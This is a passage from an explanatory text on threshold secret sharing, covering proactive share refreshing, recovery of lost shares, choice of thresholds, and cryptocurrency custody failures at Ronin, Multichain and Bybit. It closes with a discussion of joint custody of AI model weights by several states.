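
Cleverer analysis of the numbers doesn't help the thief. Suppose he has the old shares of custodians 1 and 3 and the new shares of custodians 2 and 4. For any secret he guesses, exactly one old polynomial fits the guess and the two old shares, and exactly one new polynomial fits the guess and the two new shares. The difference between them is a polynomial with a constant term of 0, and all 97² such polynomials were equally likely to be g. Every guess is therefore as plausible as it was before the thefts. A thief could steal from all five custodians over the years and still learn nothing about the secret, provided he never gets more than two shares from the same period and never sees the update values.

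Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. Refreshing its shares weekly cuts the time a thief has to reach enough custodians from five years to one week. The public key of a signing key stays the same when its shares are refreshed, so the people who verify signatures don't have to do anything.

Plain fragments can't be renewed this way, because their content is the secret itself. Cutting the secret differently can even make matters worse. Suppose a thief steals 482, the first half of the safe code 482913, and the owner responds by dealing the digits alternately into 421 and 893. If the thief then steals 893, he knows every digit except the fifth and has ten codes left to try. This kind of renewal also fails for information dispersal, because adding 7x + 3x² to the five dispersed pieces of the file 42, 10, 5 would change the file to 42, 17, 8.

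### Old shares and update messages

The old shares 57, 20 and 23 still give 42 after the refresh. If routine backups of three custodians' computers survive, a thief can use them ten years later, however often the custodians have refreshed their shares since. So each custodian has to delete every copy of his old share, and no one else can check that he did. Deletion is easier to trust on a smart card that overwrites the share than on a computer that somebody else backs up.

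The update messages need protection too. If a thief has custodian 1's old share, 57, and learns that his update was 10, she can calculate the new share, 67. For this reason, Herzberg and colleagues count a custodian whose machine is compromised during a refresh as compromised in both the period before it and the period after. The proof above gives perfect secrecy only if outsiders can't read the updates at all. Once the custodians send them encrypted over a network, secrecy depends on the encryption.

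The custodians must also renew the keys they use to communicate, or a thief who once copied a decryption key could read every later update. Each custodian generates a new key pair and signs the new public key with the old private key. A thief with the old private key can sign a false announcement, but the real custodian's announcement arrives as well. Two conflicting announcements with valid signatures prove that someone stole the key, and the custodian's machine must be reset.

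A dishonest custodian could try to destroy the secret by using a polynomial with a constant term of 1, which would turn the 42 into 43. The check in step 3 catches this because it includes no constant term. If a custodian complains about a value he received, the sender can publish it and show that it matches the encrypted message he sent. Everyone can then see which of them is lying, and the group leaves out a dishonest sender's polynomial. To catch shares that an intruder has quietly altered, the custodians also keep a list of g^f(i), in Feldman's notation, for every share and compare their lists at each refresh. They accept the majority's version, so the method requires that fewer than half the custodians be dishonest or compromised in any one period, which means at most two out of five.

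Later research relaxed some of these conditions. Herzberg and colleagues assumed a common clock and messages that arrive on time, but an attacker can delay messages by flooding the network. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh scheme that works without such timing. *Brief Announcement*, by Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), presents a refresh scheme for groups in which most members are dishonest. The complexity of refresh schemes has led to errors, as it did in threshold signing. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel published attacks on existing schemes and modifications that resist them.

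### Restoring a lost share

Suppose custodian 4 loses his share, 44. Any three others could calculate it by pooling their shares, but whoever did the calculation would also learn the secret. Herzberg and colleagues avoid this by having the helpers mask their shares by adding the values of a random polynomial that is zero at x = 4 instead of at x = 0.

Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 help, and their random contributions add up to h(x) = x² − 2x − 8, which is zero at x = 4. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are −9, −8 and −5. The helpers add these to their shares of 67, 11 and 68 and send custodian 4 the results, 58, 3 and 63. Interpolating at x = 4 takes the weights 1, −3 and 3, so he calculates

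58 − 3 × 3 + 3 × 63 = 238,

which is 44 modulo 97. If he gets curious and interpolates at zero, he gets 34 instead of 42, because h hides the secret there.

The same procedure gives a share to a new custodian. This matters because staff turnover can defeat a threshold without any theft. Suppose one of the five leaves every year and hands his share to his successor, but keeps a copy. After three years, three former custodians can rebuild the key together. If the group refreshes the shares after each departure, the three copies come from different periods, so the former custodians can't combine them.

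### How often to refresh

How often custodians can refresh their shares depends mainly on how easily they can access them. For a 32-byte key, the updates that five custodians send one another total 640 bytes, plus the commitments, which is little enough data to refresh daily. But a custodian who keeps his smart card in a bank has to fetch it for every refresh, while one who keeps his share on a networked server can refresh overnight but is easier to attack. For a key that signs four times a year, refreshing at each ceremony is a natural compromise.

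Refreshing shares requires more data transfer if the owner has shared the weights of a one-terabyte model directly. Each of the five custodians sends a terabyte of updates to each of the other four. The transfers total 20 terabytes and keep each custodian's ten-gigabit line busy for nearly an hour. Under Krawczyk's scheme, the custodians can refresh the key shares with little traffic, but their pieces of the encrypted file stay the same, so a thief can still collect those pieces over time.

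Refreshing doesn't help once somebody has rebuilt the secret and kept a copy, or has stolen three shares within one period.

### One controller, several keys

All the figures so far assume that custodians fail independently. Some of the largest thefts of cryptocurrency happened because they didn't.

Ronin is the network behind the online game Axie Infinity, run by the company Sky Mavis. In March 2022, the bridge that moved money between Ronin and Ethereum had nine validators, each with its own key. It paid out when any five had signed. The bridge counted separate signatures and did not split a key into shares. Four of the validators belonged to Sky Mavis. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), attackers compromised one of the company's employees and moved through its systems to reach all four.

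The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, the game's community organisation. In November 2021 it had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attackers could use it from inside Sky Mavis. They took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in the digital currency USDC. The US authorities attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean state group. Sky Mavis had no system for spotting large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

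Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the Ronin bridge required only five of nine validator signatures because some validators kept falling out of step with the network. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the number to eight, so a thief who controlled all four of Sky Mavis's validators would have needed four more. But withdrawals would now stop if any two validators fell out of step at once, as some had often done before.

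Multichain, which ran bridges between cryptocurrency networks, split its keys into shares and used multi-party computation to sign without assembling them. On 21 May 2023 Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. According to a company statement that Binance (2023) reproduced, the remaining staff then learned that the operators of the signing servers had lost access, and that all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account. Anyone with access to that account could presumably reach every share, but the remaining staff had no access and could not reach any of them.

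The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that police had also taken his computers, phones, hardware wallets and the word lists that restore wallets. In July about $130 million left the bridges, and it is not clear who moved it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* says the company blamed an unknown party, and that Zhaojun's sister moved a further $107 million a few days later to keep it safe. Blockworks' *Multichain* interprets the same company statement as blaming Zhaojun and his sister for the $130 million.

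One customer, the Fantom Foundation, sued over its losses in the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024). It argued that the user agreement had promised signing servers "incapable of one-person control". According to DL News, the judge noted that Multichain had publicly admitted Zhaojun's control, but he made no finding on whether the company had been involved in wrongdoing. Customers could not check the promise from outside, because a threshold signature looks the same whether five organisations or one man produced it.

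### Approvers who see the wrong thing

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The wallet required separate signatures from several people, each with a hardware device. The thieves didn't steal any of the signers' keys. Instead, they compromised a developer at Safe, the company whose web page Bybit used to prepare transactions, and altered that page. It showed the signers a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets but sent their devices a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signers approved it, with the chief executive signing last. The FBI attributed this theft to North Korea as well.

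Each signer had a separate key, but they all relied on the same web page to see what they were signing. A higher threshold would probably have added more people looking at that page. Sharing one key among them with FROST wouldn't have helped either, since it doesn't check what they sign. It would have helped if each signer had decoded the transaction on a second device, with software from another source, and compared the result with the page. A waiting period for large or unusual transactions would have given someone a chance to notice.

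Custodians of model weights face the same problem when somebody asks them to release a key. The requester may say that the weights are going to an approved evaluation program, but the custodians see the program's fingerprint, a string of characters that means nothing by itself. If all five look it up on one administrator's list, whoever controls that list can decide where the weights go. At least some of them should compile the program and calculate the fingerprint themselves.

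### Choosing t and n

Under a t-of-n threshold, any t custodians can steal the secret, and any n − t + 1 can block its use by refusing, disappearing or losing their shares. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so with n fixed, the owner can make theft harder only by making blocking easier. The table shows this trade-off if each custodian has a 0.1 chance of giving up their share to a thief between refreshes and a 0.05 chance of losing it.

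| Threshold | Needed to steal | Needed to block | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.0073 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0012 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.023 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.23 |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 0.0027 | 0.0002 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 |

Adding custodians lowers the risk of both loss and collusion if the threshold rises too, as in moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7. But each new custodian has to be as reliable as the others, and seven trustworthy, independent people are harder to find than five.

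Whether loss or theft matters more depends on the secret. If a company loses the key that signs its software, it can publish a new one with some effort, but a thief with the old key can send malware to every customer, which favors a high t. If the only copy of an archive is protected by the threshold scheme, losing it is permanent, and the owner may prefer a lower t. Theft of model weights can't be undone, while losing a backup does little harm as long as the model is still running somewhere. A 4-of-5 or 5-of-7 threshold therefore suits model weights better than 3-of-5.

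The numbers in the table are of little use if one event can affect several custodians at once. An owner can check for this by listing everything the custodians have in common, such as employers, countries, cloud providers, device makers and software. With a 3-of-5 threshold, nothing on the list should apply to more than two custodians. That requires at least three employers, three countries and three independently written programs, with the custodians split two, two and one in each case. Ronin would have failed this check because one company held four of the five validators needed and the forgotten permission gave it access to a fifth. Multichain would have failed on employers, the first item on the list.

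Owners most easily overlook software, because it is natural to give every custodian the same program. The flaws in threshold ECDSA libraries let one dishonest participant extract the others' shares, and if a group uses a single library, every custodian's software has the same flaw. Custodians can use different programs only if those programs follow a common specification, as implementations of FROST can.

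Coercion depends mainly on which countries the custodians are in. A court or security service can compel custodians on its territory, so under a 3-of-5 threshold a state with three of them can take the secret and can also prevent anyone else from using it. A single custodian's share is useless on its own, which gives him some protection if whoever is threatening him understands this. Publishing the custodians' names lets outsiders check that they are independent, but it also tells a coercer whom to target. If a custodian can raise the alarm, the others can refresh the shares without him, making the share he surrendered useless.

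Each custodian also needs a successor. Giving a deputy a copy of the share is simple, but it creates a second place from which the share can be stolen. It is safer for the deputy to hold no share until he takes over, when the remaining custodians can issue him one. The owner should record who may appoint successors, because someone who can appoint three custodians can obtain the secret without stealing any shares.

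### Custody by several states or institutions

The same arithmetic would apply if several governments, or a developer and its regulators, jointly held the key to a model's stored weights. No detailed public scheme of this kind, with named custodians and a threshold, is known, although public bodies have tried joint custody of ordinary data.

Lorünser, Munoz and Decandia Brocca describe two pilots from a European research project. In one, municipalities in Lombardy backed up citizens' data across one another's data centres and public clouds, so each no longer needed its own remote backup site. In the other, police and traffic authorities stored video evidence as secret shares on servers run by different authorities, and a data protection officer had to approve or reject each access. The approach appealed to bodies that generally trust one another but wouldn't hand over readable data. The main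 obstacle was that people struggled to set the system up. Almost all the IT professionals interviewed felt overwhelmed by the configuration options, and administrators found it too complex and time-consuming to pick providers that wouldn't collude.

States that distrust one another would need more than a simple threshold. Suppose two rival blocs of three states each hold a key under a 4-of-6 threshold. One bloc needs to win over only one state from the other to reconstruct the key. To prevent this, the dealer can first split the key into two XOR shares, one for each bloc, and then divide each share among the bloc's three members under a 2-of-3 threshold. Reconstructing the key now takes two states from each bloc, and the three members of one bloc learn nothing about the key even if they pool their shares. If each state has a 0.05 chance of losing its share, the probability that the key becomes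 unrecoverable is 0.014.

The drawback is that any two states in the same bloc can block everyone's access to the model. This is an advantage if the purpose is to keep a dangerous model shut away, but if the model runs hospitals or defences, the two states could use their veto against the others.

A stronger objection is that the other states can't verify that the developer erased every complete copy of the weights after training. Another is that whenever the model runs at ordinary speed, the complete weights are in the memory of machines in some country, and that country's government can send soldiers to the data centre. The custodians could insist on attested hardware, but only a few companies make it, and a state that controls one of them might be able to forge the attestation. A state with enough chips can also train its own model and leave the arrangement. The remaining members could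 then refresh their shares without it, if enough of them are left to reach the threshold.
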